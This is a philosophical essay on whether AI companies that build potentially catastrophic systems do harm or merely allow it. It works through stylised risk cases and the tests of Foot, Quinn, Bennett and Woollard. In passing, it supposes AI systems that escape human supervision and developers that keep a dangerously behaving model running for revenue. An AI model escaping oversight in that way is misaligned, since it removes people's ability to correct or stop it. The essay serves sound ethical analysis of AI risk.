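# Doing harm, allowing harm and the ethics of advancing dangerous AI

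## The developer's choice and the terms needed to judge it

Several companies are building AI systems that their own leaders and researchers think could destroy humanity. Some of these people defend the work morally by arguing that the technology is coming anyway and that the world is safer if careful developers build it than if careless ones do. Moral philosophers have long distinguished between doing harm and allowing it. If a company's system kills people, the company has done something to them, whereas if it stays out and a rival's system kills the same people, it has at most failed to save them. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters when the danger is equally great either way, and the developers' defence depends partly on who is right.

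Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has written about both the danger of advanced AI and its reasons for developing it. In the prospectus for its sale of shares in October 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In September 2025, an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. He answered that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

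Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him agreeing with Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just quit over the danger. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, added in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He said they build it anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Only the fear of competitors looks like a moral justification.

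### The risk-reduction argument

The justification is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not a given careful company builds it. If the company stays out, less careful developers will determine how it arrives. On this argument, taking part lowers the total risk of catastrophe, so the company is morally permitted to do so even though its own systems are dangerous.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front than to leave that ground to others. It also grants that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic accepts "full responsibility for our actions regardless" and does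 not argue that competition makes others responsible for what it does.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) claims that the world can face less danger from AI with Anthropic in it than without it, because other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and because its practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match them. Amodei asks candidates who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says explicitly that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

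There are two arguments here, and they are easy to confuse. In the first, the careful company's system replaces a worse one. In the second, a rival still builds the worse system, but the careful company's influence makes it less bad. The company's moral position differs between the two. If its system replaces the rival's, the company has made all the danger that remains. If it works by influence, it reduces the danger from the rival's system but adds a danger of its own.

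Amodei admits that Anthropic has the most influence when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He still rejects a halt. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He wants the industry to slow down instead, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

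Many people who once sympathised with the company think it has misjudged the risks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Coxon complained that its staff understand the danger but are still "locked in a race to get there first". If the critics are right that the world is in more danger with the company than without it, the risk-reduction argument fails because its factual premise is false, and no theory of doing and allowing is needed to explain why. The dispute would then be an empirical one about the risks. The moral distinction makes a difference of its own only if the developers are right, or nearly right, about the risks and building is still wrong.

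### Doing, allowing and the rule against harm

A person does harm by being its active source, and allows harm by failing to prevent a harm that has another source when they could have prevented it. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with two examples. If I push a man's head under water and he drowns, I have killed him. If he is already in deep water and cannot swim, and I leave him there, I have let him die. In both cases he would be alive if I had behaved differently, so the distinction cannot depend on whether my behavior made a difference to the outcome. Philosophers have rival theories about exactly where the line falls.

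Some acts are neither clearly doing harm nor clearly allowing it. Suppose someone takes down the fence around a pond, and a stranger's child later drowns there. That person did not push the child in, but did more than stand by. Philosophers call this enabling harm, which means removing an obstacle to a harm, or making it possible, without being its direct source. A company might enable harm if its published research helps a rival finish a dangerous system.

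Two other distinctions get mixed up with this one, and both come up constantly in arguments about AI. One is intention. A driver who swerves to avoid a crowd and hits a pedestrian has killed the pedestrian, though she meant no such thing, and a man can quite deliberately let a child drown in order to inherit the child's money. It therefore settles nothing that AI developers do not want a catastrophe. The other is certainty. Take a poisoner who adds small doses to someone's meals, with a 20% chance that the victim survives. If the victim dies, the poisoner has killed him; the chance of survival does not turn the killing into a letting die. By the same reasoning, a company whose system had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, and did, would have killed them. (What to say about the company if it gets lucky is a harder question.)

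The remaining terms concern how to judge such acts. The expected outcome of an act is the set of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. The mathematician Olle Häggström works through an example in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). If releasing a new AI model carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, then the expected number of deaths is

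8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000.

Häggström is reluctant to let that figure alone decide the matter, because decision theorists have never agreed on how to treat a tiny probability of an enormous loss. This worry mostly goes away with the probabilities that developers themselves cite. One in five is not tiny, and a one-in-five chance of 8 billion people dying amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths.

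Consequentialists hold that only an act's results make it right or wrong. When the results are uncertain, they usually advise judging the act by its expected outcome, so if two acts have the same expected outcome, neither is better than the other. A consequentialist can still care who builds a dangerous system, for example because one company would share the profits more widely or because its example would tempt others into the race. But these are further results, and the expected outcome includes them. If the expected outcomes are still equal, it makes no moral difference which company causes the deaths.

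Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong for reasons other than their results. Most accept constraints, which are rules against a kind of act that apply even in some cases where breaking the rule would turn out better. Philippa Foot's example is a judge who can either frame and execute an innocent man or allow rioters to kill five innocent people. Fewer people die if the judge kills the man, but Foot thought that killing him would be wrong. A constraint against killing is one way to explain why.

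A deontologist may also prefer one option when both would lead to the same number of deaths. Frances Kamm imagines a runaway trolley heading for five people, and a bystander who could turn it onto a side track where there are five others. If only the number of deaths mattered, either choice would be permissible, but Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must leave the trolley alone. Warren Quinn's view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, suggests a reason. He holds that people have both a right against being harmed and a right to be helped, and that it takes much more to override the right against being harmed. On this view, saving five people is a strong reason to act, but not strong enough to justify killing five others.

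Someone can therefore agree that an act has good results and still ask whether it is permissible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith acknowledges this distinction in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he explains his move to the company.

### Three cases

Real AI companies differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the moral question by looking at them, so a simplified example helps. A careful company, A, and a careless company, B, could each build a dangerous system. If A stays out, B builds, and there is a 20% risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The three cases differ in what happens if A builds instead.

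| | Risk from A's system | Risk from B's system | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays out (all cases) | none | 20% | 20% |
| Case 1: A builds, B drops out | 20% | none | 20% |
| Case 2: A builds, B drops out | 15% | none | 15% |
| Case 3: both build | 5% | 12% | 17% |

These figures are stipulations, not forecasts, though 20% is within the range that prominent people in the field give. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction from AI, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. The 20% figure is well above the typical answer of 5% in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Nolan cites. Each stipulated figure covers a company's whole programme, from its first dangerous system to its last, which matters because small risks accumulate. Häggström points out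 that a company that accepts a 2% risk for one model will presumably accept it for the next, and at that rate the chance of survival falls below 50% by the thirty-fifth release.

The example also adds the risks, so 5% and 12% make 17%. If the two systems were independent dangers, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.88), or about 16.4%. Addition gives a higher figure because it counts twice the scenarios in which both systems would be fatal. The 0.6-point difference does not affect the moral argument. The example holds everything else equal, including the benefits of the technology, when it arrives, and who lives under it if all goes well.

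Case 1 tests whether doing harm is worse in itself than allowing it. A's care has achieved nothing, because its system is exactly as dangerous as the one B would have built. A consequentialist would therefore neither object to A's building nor recommend it. Anyone who thinks A ought to stay out must think so because A would be creating the danger rather than only failing to stop B. No developer defends itself by describing Case 1, since building doesn't reduce the risk. Like Kamm's trolley case, Case 1 is useful because the outcomes are equally bad either way, so any remaining objection must rest on something other than the outcomes.

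Case 2 is the purest form of the replacement version of the developers' argument. Here A's care does lower the total risk, by five percentage points to 15%, which means 400 million fewer expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. A consequentialist will say that A is required to build, and not just permitted to, if Case 2 describes its only options. The question is whether a constraint can forbid A to lower the total risk, on the ground that all of the remaining 15% would come from A's own system.

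Case 3 is about offsetting, which means pairing an act that raises a risk with another that lowers risk by as much or more. A's system adds five percentage points of risk, but A also publishes safety work that B adopts, which cuts the risk from B's system from 20% to 12%. Total risk therefore falls by three points, or 240 million expected deaths. Can A set the eight points it removes against the five it adds? A consequentialist prefers Case 2 to Case 3 because the total risk is lower. But the risk that A itself creates is three times as high in Case 2, so someone who cares mainly about what A does to people will find Case 3 easier to excuse.

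Case 3 is the closest of the three to what Amodei describes, because Anthropic's rivals have not dropped out and the benefit he claims comes from their adopting its methods. The match depends on two assumptions. First, the 12% must already include any risk added because A's presence makes B hurry, a drawback Amodei concedes. Second, A must be unable to do the safety work without building a dangerous system of its own. Askell and colleagues suggest something like this when they write that commercial success lets Anthropic do research on the most advanced models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. If A could do the same work, with the same effect on B, without building a system, the total risk would be 12%, and the five points of risk from A's system would bring no benefit.

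## Which ways of advancing AI count as doing harm

In Case 3, the careful company, A, releases a dangerous system, publishes safety work that its rival B adopts, and may also make B hurry. If B's system then kills everyone, it is unclear whether A has done harm, allowed it, or neither, and a rule against doing harm is no use until that question is settled.

Philosophers have proposed several tests for distinguishing doing harm from allowing it. They developed these tests using hypothetical cases about boulders, poisoned drinks and trapped strangers, where the tests mostly give the same result. AI development is harder to classify because much of what a company does to advance AI takes effect through other people's decisions, and the harm itself would come from a machine.

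### Four tests

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot starts from the idea that a death results from a particular sequence of events. To determine who did the harm, she asks how each person was related to that sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four relations that she distinguished across her papers. A person initiates a fatal sequence by starting it, as a poisoner does, and sustains it by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. Both are ways of doing harm. A person enables a sequence by removing something that would have stopped it, and forbears to prevent it by letting it continue. Foot treats both of these as ways of allowing harm.

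Foot's standard example is a pair of rescues. In both, rescuers are racing in a jeep to reach five people before the tide drowns them. In the first, they hear of another man in danger elsewhere and drive on without him. In the second, the man is stuck on the narrow road ahead, and they can reach the five only by driving over him. One man dies and five live in both cases, but Foot thinks the rescuers may leave the man to die and may not run him over, because running him over would start the sequence that kills him. For the same reason, she says, a manufacturer may not knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while making a substance that would save many, even if the poisoning is only a side effect. The manufacturer's position is closer to an AI developer's than those in most of the classic examples.

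It is hard to say when a sequence belongs to someone else. The threat need not have existed before the agent came along, as a case from Warren Quinn shows. A helpful man usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The man has let his neighbour die, though it sounds odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger before the man left. Woollard's survey of the debate, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, concludes that timing doesn't matter and that the sequence must be "appropriately independent" of the agent's behaviour. But every harm that someone does or allows depends on their behaviour in some way, and Foot never explains which kind of dependence counts.

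Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends the view that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. He sorts cases without appealing to sequences, by finding the agent's most direct contribution to the harm, meaning the one that most directly explains it. If that contribution is an action, the agent does the harm, and if it is a failure to act, the agent allows it. The rescuers who drive past the man in danger allow his death, even though they are acting. Their driving explains his death only by explaining why they did not stop for him, so their most direct contribution is the failure to stop.

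Quinn adds that a person can do harm through an object's action instead of their own. Suppose a man is travelling by train to rescue five people and sees someone on the track ahead. He could stop the train, but then he would reach the five too late, so he does nothing. Quinn holds that the man kills the person on the track. He controls the train and wants it to keep going, so the train acts for him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn would say the man only let the person die if he had some other reason for not stopping the train and would not have minded someone else stopping it.

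Companies that keep AI systems running are often in the passenger's position. Suppose a model already in use starts to behave dangerously, and its developer could switch it off but leaves it on because customers are paying for it. On Quinn's test, the developer may be doing the harm that follows, even though it doesn't have to act to keep the model running, because it controls the model and wants it to keep running.

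However, control and intention do not always distinguish doing harm from allowing it. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard imagines a man who sees a log rolling towards his enemy. He could stop it with a large stone, but he does nothing because he wants his enemy hurt. He has both control and intention, but he only allows the harm. A driver who is too frightened to swerve when her car skids towards a pedestrian does harm if the car hits him, even though she doesn't intend to. Quinn's test also has a more basic gap. He never says what makes something an action, so the test doesn't explain why pushing a boulder is an action rather than a failure to leave the boulder where it was.

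In *Morality and Consequences*, Jonathan Bennett (1980) represents all the ways a person could have moved at a given moment as a square, and draws a line across it between the movements that would have led to the harm and those that would not. The person is positively responsible for the harm if only a small part of the square leads to it, and negatively responsible if nearly all of the square does. If John pushes a parked vehicle off a cliff, his responsibility is positive, because very few of the movements open to him would have sent it over. If the vehicle is already rolling and John does not put a rock in its way, his responsibility is negative, because almost anything he might have done would have left it to roll.

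Each part of the square contains infinitely many movements, so Bennett compares the two parts by how specific their movements are instead of counting them. For every movement that would kick the rock into place, there is an equally specific one in which John's foot goes slightly wide, and there are countless others that are nothing like an attempt to move a rock. So the part of the square in which the vehicle survives must be much smaller.

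Critics of Bennett's test usually object with cases about standing still. Henry is in a sealed room with metallic dust in the air. If he stays still, the dust will settle, close an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement would keep the dust in the air. Only one of Henry's options leads to Bill's death, so on Bennett's test Henry is positively responsible if he stands still. Quinn paired this with a case in which any movement would set off a motion detector and kill Bill. Nearly all of Henry's options are fatal in that case, so if he waves an arm and blows Bill up, the test makes him only negatively responsible. Most people would say the opposite in both cases.

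Bennett stood by his verdict about the dust. In *Negation and Abstention*, he asks readers to picture Henry sweating and straining to keep still because he wants the explosion. That does feel rather like making the explosion happen. But it is much harder to believe that a man who waves at a motion detector, knowing what it will do, merely lets someone die.

Applying Bennett's account to a company raises a further problem. He can compare regions of the square only because space and time, and so bodily movement, can be measured objectively. He admits that colours have no similar measure, and corporate strategies have none either. Training and releasing an advanced model takes a long series of very particular decisions, while not releasing one takes almost none, and that difference is probably enough for a verdict. For subtler acts, it is unclear what "most of the things the company could have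 done" means.

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to fill a gap in Foot's account of sequences. She distinguishes substantial facts, which can be links in a harmful sequence, from facts that normally serve only as background. For example, the fact that a boulder is rolling is substantial, but the fact that there is no wall in its path is not. On her account, an agent does harm when an unbroken series of substantial facts leads from the agent's behaviour to the victim.

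In her main example, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital. A boulder blocks his road, so he pushes it aside, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor. An unbroken series of events connects Bob's push to Victor's death. In another version, the boulder is already rolling, and Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but he would then reach the hospital too late. If he drives on, only the absence of his car connects him to Victor's death. An absence of that kind breaks the series, so Bob merely allows Victor to die.

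Some absences count as links, however. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (Blair, 2015), a review of Woollard's later book, describes how she handles the case of an actor who fails to turn up for a performance. Woollard counts an absence as substantial if it goes against what people take for granted, and people take it for granted that actors turn up. That explains why the actor has spoiled the evening and not just allowed it to go badly.

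Blair thinks Woollard's account makes too much depend on what people are used to. Suppose a woman fed up with car thieves removes the brake cable from her own car, and a thief takes the car and dies in a crash. She seems to have done harm, and on Woollard's account this is because nobody expects a car to have no brakes. But if everyone in the neighbourhood had been removing brake cables for years, the missing cable would surprise nobody, and the account would imply that she merely allowed the harm. Blair finds this hard to believe. The objection matters for AI because developers help to set expectations. If skipping safety tests became normal in the industry, it would be strange for that to turn doing harm into merely allowing it.

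### Removing a barrier

The tests give different results when someone's only action is to remove a protection. Foot counts such acts as enabling, and so as allowing harm, while Quinn and Bennett count them as doing harm. If John kicks away a rock that would have stopped a rolling vehicle, Bennett groups him with the man who pushed the vehicle.

Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that removing a barrier to harm sometimes counts as doing harm and sometimes as allowing it. Someone leaps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up, and an enemy whisks the net away. The enemy seems plainly to have killed the jumper. A doctor who unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others seems to have let that patient die. The person who pulls the lever on a gallows removes only a trapdoor from under the condemned man, but nobody would say that this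 person merely allowed him to hang. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that many guns work in a similar way, since pulling the trigger in effect removes a barrier. Anyone who says that removing a barrier is always allowing harm therefore has to explain why shooting someone with such a gun seems to be doing harm.

On Jeff McMahan's solution, removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the remover provided the barrier and it either needs further effort to keep working or has not yet started working. Suppose an accountant misunderstands his instructions and is about to send a tenth of a client's income to a starving village, and the client phones to stop him. The money was the client's and had not yet reached anyone, so she allows the villagers to die. The jumper's enemy had not provided the net, so he killed the jumper. The gallows case is still awkward, because McMahan's conditions may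 imply that a hangman who owns the trapdoor merely allows the death.

Woollard thinks that whether removing a barrier does harm or merely allows it depends on whom the barrier belongs to. Suppose the client's bank account has been sending its interest to the village every month for a year, so the aid is already working and needs no effort from her. Woollard holds that if she withdrew her money, she would still only be allowing harm, because the money is hers. Similarly, Bob allows Victor's death if he drives his own car out of the boulder's path, but kills him if the car he moves is Victor's.

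Samuel Rickless defends the simple view that all such removals are allowings. He suspects that people condemn the jumper's enemy as a killer because of the enemy's malice. He thinks a passer-by who moved the same net to catch five other people would only have allowed the first jumper to die. He treats the gallows differently because nothing was threatening the man until someone pulled the lever, so pulling it initiated the fatal sequence. The point about malice is fair, but *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* offers two cases in which malice plays no part. A man moves a net to save his wife from another fire. In one version the net is his, and in the other it belongs to the person who has just jumped. His motive is the same in both, yet taking the jumper's own net still looks like doing harm.

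Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put these cases in a third category, separate from doing and allowing harm, which they call enabling harm. In their sense, someone enables harm if something they did is relevant to it, but no complete causal process runs from what they did to the harm. They hold that a person must make greater sacrifices to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and greater sacrifices to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. Barry and Øverland also worked with Matthew Lindauer on experiments which, they argue, show that ordinary people treat removing barriers as a separate category.

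Other philosophers accept a third category but weigh it differently. Matthew Hanser thinks preventing someone from being saved is normally no worse than allowing harm, though it is worse if the resources that would have saved them did not belong to the agent. For AI, it looks more useful to place the third category between doing and allowing harm, because a company that helps a rival build a deadly system has done more than stand by but less than if it had released the system itself.

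### When other people choose

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally breaks the causal connection between the first person and the harm. In one of their examples, a man drops a lighted cigarette in some bracken. The flames are about to die out when a stranger, who is not working with him, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker did not. On this principle, if A publishes a training method and B's staff decide to use it to build and release a system that kills people, their decision can mean that A did not cause the deaths.

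Woollard leaves room for something similar. She observes that people do not usually say someone did or allowed a harm if the sequence leading to it ran wholly through another person's independent will, but she does not work out when this is so. This exception must have some limit, because an employer who hires a gunman is still to blame for the killing even if the gunman freely chooses to pull the trigger. Foot notes that having someone killed is not strictly killing him, though it seems morally just the same. Bennett counts a person who hires or forces a killer as positively responsible for the death.

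Most cases in AI fall between the hired gunman and the stranger with the petrol. If a terrorist reads a published method and uses it to build a weapon, the terrorist's choice is free, deliberate and informed, so Hart and Honoré's principle clearly applies. A rival lab that releases a dangerous system does not want a catastrophe and probably thinks its system is safe enough, so its choice is deliberate but not fully informed about the harm. The principle is weaker here, as it would be for someone who hands a careless driver the keys to a car with faulty brakes. It is weaker still if the publisher knew about a danger that the rival did not.

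Threats can make a choice less than free, but ordinary commercial pressure is not usually that kind of threat. A company that cuts its testing because a competitor is ahead has still chosen to do so. People who act together, such as colleagues in one company, cannot treat each other's choices as if they were a stranger's. Hart and Honoré's principle therefore does more to excuse a developer for what its rivals do than to excuse an employee for what the employer does.

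### When a machine does the harm

Blame is harder to assign when an AI system pursues its own plans than when someone pushes a boulder, which has no will. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, notes that many ethicists credit automated systems with agency of their own, which leads some of them to worry about a responsibility gap when such a system kills someone. The machine may be the wrong kind of thing to blame, and the people behind it may have had too little control to be blamed either.

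Woollard uses driverless cars to consider how this affects the constraint against harm. She discusses Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, who argue that such machines are closer to natural disasters than to agents, because they lack the conscious states needed to act for reasons. The three still think that deliberately building and deploying a machine to kill a particular woman is hardly less wrong than killing her oneself. Woollard observes that this judgment concerns people who program a machine to violate someone's rights, and that it is unclear what the three would say about people who fail to program it not to. AI developers who fear a catastrophe are in the second position, since they don't want to build a machine that kills but may fail to avoid building one.

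Woollard's frightened driver shows why people who advance AI may count as doing harm even if they don't intend it. People treat an ordinary car as an extension of its driver, so the driver counts as doing what the car does even when the driver has merely frozen. This understanding developed over a long period of living with cars, and there is no equivalent yet for autonomous machines. Woollard thinks society may have to settle by convention whether to identify a driverless car with its designer, owner or user, or to treat it as an agent in its own right. She rejects the view that the constraint against doing harm does not apply to driverless cars at all. If a driverless car is rushing a dying passenger to hospital and an innocent pedestrian is stuck in the road, the car should stop, as a human driver should, because the pedestrian needs protection from being run over in either case.

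Another possible way to assign the harm is by who controls the system. Woollard describes a later proposal by Nyholm that people who can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off should answer for what it does, much as the senior members of a team answer for their subordinates. This works for systems that people still supervise. In the worst scenarios for AI, though, the system has escaped supervision, so the developer loses control just before the harm. That loss of control can hardly excuse the developer, since Bob still kills Victor even though he loses control of the boulder as soon as he has pushed it.

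A developer would have a better excuse if the system had a mind of its own. Woollard discusses Christian List, who argues that machines could one day make moral judgments and count as morally responsible agents. The developer could then say that the harm came about through another agent's will, and compare itself to the parent of a murderer. The comparison is weak, because training shapes a model's aims far more directly than upbringing shapes a child's, and because the developer chose when to release the model and to whom. A will that a company has made, tested and put on the market is not independent of the company in the sense that Hart and Honoré's account requires. It is more natural to treat the systems that companies sell now as something through which their developers act.

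However, if a customer deliberately uses a model to harm other people, the developer contributes to that harm only through the customer's choice. The case then looks more like publishing a dangerous method than releasing a dangerous machine.

### Five ways of advancing AI

None of these philosophers devised a test for AI companies, so the verdicts in the table extend their views. Each verdict is for a case in which a catastrophe has happened and the act in question contributed to it. Whether the constraint also covers risks that never lead to harm is a separate question. Under Bennett's name, "doing" means positive responsibility, which is broader than killing.

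| Act | Foot | Quinn | Bennett | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying one's own dangerous system | Doing | Doing | Doing | Doing |
| Publishing a method that others use | Allowing, by enabling | Doing | Doing | Unsettled: the series runs through someone else's will |
| Intensifying a race by competing | Doing if the rival would otherwise have stopped; if not, probably enabling | Doing | Probably doing | Probably allowing |
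| Working on safety inside such a company | Enabling, if the work makes release possible | Doing, if the work makes release possible | Doing, if the work makes release possible | Unsettled: depends on how far colleagues act as one agent |
| Declining to campaign for a halt | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |

All four tests agree about deployment. The company starts the sequence, its most direct contribution is an action, few of its options would have led to this system's killing anyone, and an unbroken series of substantial facts leads from the release to the deaths. (If a rival was certain to cause the same deaths anyway, Bennett's test goes wrong. That problem belongs with the argument that someone else would build it.)

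Foot thinks it permissible to divert an existing threat so that it kills fewer people, for example by turning a runaway tram towards one person and away from five, or by diverting a flood to a place where fewer people will drown. But she also says that we may not start a flood to stop a fire, even when the fire would kill more people. A developer might argue that it is only diverting a threat, because dangerous AI was already on its way and the company has redirected it towards a better outcome. In Case 2, however, company A does not take over B's system and make it safer. It builds another system, and B drops out. A has therefore created a new threat, though a smaller one than B's system would have been.

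Deployment also continues after release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle about a woman who puts poison in a teapot in the morning and could still warn her victim in the afternoon. If she keeps quiet, she fails to stop her earlier act from becoming a killing. Nathan Hanna argues that this is worse than merely allowing harm but not as bad as doing it. If she must choose between warning her one victim and saving five strangers from drowning, she should warn the victim. But she may not drive over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. A company that discovers a fatal flaw in a model it has released is in much the same position. It has a stronger duty to withdraw the model than a bystander would have, but there are limits on what it may do to get the model back.

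The tests disagree about publishing. Quinn's and Bennett's tests require only an action, and publishing is one. Foot would say that the publisher removed an obstacle, the rival's ignorance. That description is slightly misleading, because publishing gives the rival a method it did not have, whereas Bob only leaves a gap when he moves his car. The rival's possession of the method is a positive fact, so on Woollard's account only the rival's own decision to use the method interrupts the series. Barry and Øverland's definition of enabling, which requires an incomplete causal process, also fits a removed net more easily than a published paper. Publishing is still the clearest case of enabling on the list in the looser sense that covers making a harm possible.

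More strangely, McMahan's conditions imply that a company merely allows harm when it publishes its own dangerous discovery. The barrier to the harm is secrecy, which the company provided by keeping the discovery to itself and must keep making an effort to maintain. But nobody was in danger from the discovery until the company made it, so it seems wrong to describe the company as just withdrawing its help. McMahan's conditions have the same problem with the hangman who owns the trapdoor.

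Bennett thinks someone can be positively instrumental in a death without having killed the person. In his example, he opens the gate at a railway crossing, which raises someone's chance of being hit by a train from zero to 10%, and a train then hits them. He says he would not have killed them because the probability was low. That cannot be the whole explanation, because someone who plays Russian roulette with a stranger's head has only a one-in-six chance of killing the stranger, but has certainly killed him if the gun goes off. The cases also differ because a train still has to come along after the gate is opened. Publishing a method is like opening the gate, whereas releasing a system that has a 5% chance of killing everyone is more like firing the revolver, though with a lower probability of death.

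Racing is the hardest of the five to classify. Amodei concedes that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Suppose that A's progress frightens B into skipping its safety tests. If B would have abandoned its project without the competition, then A has kept a fatal sequence going that would otherwise have stopped. Foot calls that sustaining, which is a way of doing harm. If B would have gone ahead anyway, only more carefully, then A has at most helped to remove a safeguard. On Woollard's test, A's only connection with the deaths may be the safety tests that B did not run. Because those tests were B's own and B chose to drop them, their absence would normally break the series. On Quinn's test, these differences don't matter. Because competing is an action, A did harm, and so did every other company whose progress worried B. That is too broad, since a shop that lowers its prices has not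 done harm when a rival shop responds by neglecting its fire exits.

Safety research that makes a system less dangerous and changes nothing else helps prevent harm, so the question of whether the researcher does or allows harm does not arise. But a technique that makes a model more reliable can also make it fit to sell. If the company would not have released the model without the researcher's work, that work removed an obstacle to the release. Foot would call this enabling, while Quinn and Bennett would have to say that the researcher did harm.

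It is also unclear how far a company's acts are its employees' acts. McMahan allows that people can act on one another's behalf or as a team, so a second firefighter who moves the net a colleague set up may still count as withdrawing the team's own aid. By the same reasoning, if a company does harm by releasing its system, a researcher on the team may share in doing that harm, not just in enabling it. None of the four tests covers how to divide what a group does among its members. A plausible division would not hold the company's cook responsible for the catastrophe, but it would include more people than the one who pressed the button.

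The verdicts are again the same for someone who declines to campaign for a halt. If campaigning would have worked, that person allowed the harm. If it would have made no difference, they did not allow it, since nobody can allow what they could not have prevented. The exceptions are people whose silence is like the actor's absence. A government inspector who fails to raise the alarm when that is their job may be doing harm on Foot's view or Woollard's. A chief executive who could halt the company's own system but lets it run for the revenue is also doing more than declining to campaign, and is like Quinn's passenger, who could pull the cord but chooses not to.

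Some of the disagreement about the middle three acts arises because Quinn and Bennett ask whether the agent did something that mattered, while Foot and Woollard ask how it mattered. For AI, the second question seems more useful. Nearly everyone in the industry does something that matters, and a test that puts a research paper, a price cut and a lethal release in the same class is of little use to anyone choosing between them. People's prior opinions probably also contribute to the disagreement. In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that moral appraisals influence whether people classify behaviour as doing or allowing. Someone who already thinks a company reckless will be quicker to say that it did the harm than an admirer, who will more readily find a rival that stood between the company and the harm.

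In Case 3, the five percentage points of risk from A's own system are a risk of harm that A would do. If competition from A has added to the 12% risk from B's system, A is probably enabling the added part, and would be doing harm rather than enabling it only if B would otherwise have stopped. A at most allows the rest of the 12%.

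## Whether doing harm is worse when the expected outcome is the same

If A releases a deadly system, A does harm by all four tests. If A stays out and B releases one, A at most allows harm. In Case 1 the danger is 20% either way, so the distinction between doing and allowing gives A a reason to stay out only if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Philosophers call this claim the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, and many of them reject it. They can agree that killing differs from letting die but think the difference is morally irrelevant, like the difference between poisoning someone's tea and poisoning their coffee.

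### The drowned cousins

The best-known argument against the doctrine comes from *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels, 1975), a paper written for doctors. Rachels attacked the view that a doctor may sometimes let a patient die but may never kill one. He compared two men who will each inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones goes into the bathroom planning to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands there, ready to push the boy's head back under if he has to, and the boy drowns without Jones touching him.

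Rachels designed the cases to differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die. If that difference mattered in itself, Jones would have at least a partial defense in saying that he only stood and watched. Rachels thinks it is "no defense at all", and concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. He suggests that people think otherwise because most of the killings they hear about are murders, while most of the cases of letting die involve doctors acting out of kindness. They mistake this difference in motive for a moral difference between killing and letting die. People could make a similar mistake about AI if they picture the company that releases a dangerous system as greedy and the one that stays out as principled.

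Scott Hill objects that the two cases don't match. Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, but Smith could not merely let him die, because the boy was in no danger until Smith arrived. Hill adds a third case, in which a man finds his cousin already drowning and kills him instead of letting him drown. In Hill's view, this man behaves worse than Smith or Jones, and the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. But the man may instead seem worse because anyone who insists on doing the killing himself must be unusually vicious. Still, A's choice in Case 1 has the same structure as this man's, since B's system already threatens everyone and A can either leave that threat alone or replace it with its own.

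Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that if killing the man responsible would bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. If she is right, people overlook a difference between the two men when asked only which is worse. Richard Trammell suggests that both men are so malicious that readers may be unable to detect a subtler difference, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*.

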